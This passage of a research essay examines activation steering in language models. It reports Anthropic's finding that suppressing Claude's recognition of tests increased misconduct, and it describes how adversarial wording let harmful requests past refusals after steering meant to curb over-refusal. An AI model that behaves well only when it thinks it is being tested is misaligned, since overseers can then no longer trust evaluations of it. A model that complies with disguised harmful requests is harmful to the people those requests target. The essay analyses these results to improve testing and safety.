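Reversibility would matter less here. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), describe a study by Elazar and colleagues that removed an attribute from a model's activations and then restored it to see whether the original behaviour returned. In Anthropic's scenarios, an experimenter could restore awareness after the model had begun to misbehave, or add it to a model that misbehaves without steering. If good behaviour did not return, the edit might have damaged something else, or the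 text the model wrote while steered might be leading it to keep misbehaving. A failure would therefore weaken the conclusion without refuting it.

Anthropic also found some evidence without steering. It took ten replies to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked only at the replies that did not mention a test. Among these, the four features that had grown during training predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. The correlation is weak, as Anthropic stresses, but it suggests that the features play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Steering also increased misconduct more in the earlier version than in the final one, so the final model's improvement probably did not come only from recognising tests.

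The experiments give good evidence that some directions related to tests can influence misconduct. They do not establish how often Claude would misbehave if it did not recognise tests, because possible errors could make the estimate too high or too low, and nobody has measured their size. According to Anthropic's later report on Claude Sonnet 5, that model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier ones, but this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

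### Steering a model that people use

For control, effectiveness and off-target effects matter most, because they determine what users receive. A vector meant to make a support assistant friendlier has to produce friendlier replies and leave the advice correct, but it doesn't have to correspond to an internal variable for friendliness. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may only require finding the set of directions that several related concepts share, whereas correcting one stored fact requires isolating that fact.

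How much composition matters depends on how often steering is on. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies have a fault, and steering corrects 90% of these, or 180. If it also spoils 1% of the other 9,800 replies, it creates 98 new faults. If it spoils 2%, it creates 196, more than it corrects. When a fault is rare, most replies don't need the edit, so even a small rate of failed null edits can cancel the benefit.

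An operator can reduce this problem by steering only when a classifier detects a relevant request. Composition then matters mainly when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report for these models, the company announced that it would steer them in a narrow set of cases, without telling users, to avoid helping users develop frontier AI. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and users can now see when the system switches them to an older model. Secret steering makes composition failures harder to find, because a user who gets a poor answer to a harmless question can't tell that steering caused it.

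Reversibility matters little if the operator can switch steering off, since the weights have not changed and a new conversation starts from the original model. In an ongoing conversation, however, the model continues from the steered replies it has already given. Switching steering off also can't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The operator can also check fairly directly whether an output would have been harmful without the intervention, a counterfactual question that Joshi and colleagues give as an example. For a single reply, the operator can rerun the same prompt with steering off and the same random draws. The answer does not depend on what the vector represents, because the question is about the edit itself. The answer is less certain in a long conversation, since the user might have written something else after a different reply.

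### Automatic steering compared with prompting

Off-target effects can make steering impractical even when it achieves its purpose. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses values for those features.

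The researchers tried 14 instructions, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, on two Llama models. For each instruction, the models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence. For comparison, the researchers also ran a condition where they only put the instruction in the prompt.

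| Model and measure | Neither | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

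Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but the models got many more answers wrong. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. However, prompting hardly changed the larger model's average behaviour, so part of its advantage comes from having little effect. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they changed behaviour equally and then compare how much accuracy the models lost.

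The averages also hide large differences between instructions. Steering the smaller model to be educational reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options, and steering it to be humorous reduced it to 32.2%. Some of these losses may not reflect lost knowledge, because replies without an answer in the required format counted as wrong.

Steering towards a diplomatic tone did much less harm. The unsteered replies already scored at least 4.0 for diplomacy, so this was close to a null edit. The smaller model still answered 60.8% of the questions correctly, about three points below its unsteered average. That difference is roughly six questions and could be due to chance.

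Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength. Since the best strength varies between features and models, a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. Their results are good evidence against using this tool's default settings for work that requires correct answers, but they don't show that steering always causes such a loss of accuracy.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

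Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The steering should not change the model's general abilities or its refusal of harmful requests. They also checked whether the model still refused harmful requests that were worded to get past its safeguards.

Researchers applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Steering generally reduced unnecessary refusals. It mostly preserved the models' scores for knowledge, mathematics and fluency, as well as their refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. But adversarial prompts succeeded more often after steering in all four models, even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

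Their explanation is that adversarial wording moves a harmful request's activation closer to those of harmless requests. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests can then affect the disguised request too. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because it is based on inspecting a two-dimensional summary of the activations.

An operator who tested only ordinary requests would have thought the edit safe. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that only two included tests of closely related behaviours. None included tests of whether those behaviours survived a change in the kind of prompt. A table of off-target effects for a safety feature therefore has to include results from prompts designed to defeat the feature.

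### Is it enough that steering works?

Joshi and colleagues contrast their position with the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers should judge a method by its results on test tasks chosen because success on them would bring researchers closer to their final goal. On this view, measures such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations are less useful because they give little evidence about what the model has learned.

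This is a strong argument for many uses of steering. If a company wants more formal replies to routine letters, it can test the vector on thousands of such letters and check the replies for tone and factual accuracy. A good result justifies using the vector for that purpose, even if the steered replies are not valid counterfactuals of the unsteered ones. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similarly useful. They gave Anthropic a reason to call for more realistic tests, even if 8% is not the true rate of misconduct.

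Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions, because several explanations of what happens inside the model can account for the same success, and some of them imply failure elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

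The results on refusal show how this can happen. A vector might make the model better at recognising harmless requests, or make it answer any request it internally represents as harmless. Both explanations predict good results on ordinary requests, but only the second predicts that the model will more often answer harmful requests disguised as harmless ones.

A pragmatist can respond by adding disguised requests to the test. This works if the conditions of use are stable and the experimenter can sample from them, as with the routine letters. It works less well against people who keep inventing new attacks, and Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a vector on known attacks may not protect against new ones. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They expect causal analysis to predict which new conditions will cause failures, but acknowledge that researchers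 have not yet tested this prediction in advance.

Null edits would be an easy way to start. When the aim of steering is to reduce unnecessary refusals, every harmless request that the model already answers is a null case. An experimenter could measure how much each vector changes those answers, then check whether the vectors that change them most also weaken safety most under adversarial prompts. If so, a composition test would be useful even to people who only want to control the model.
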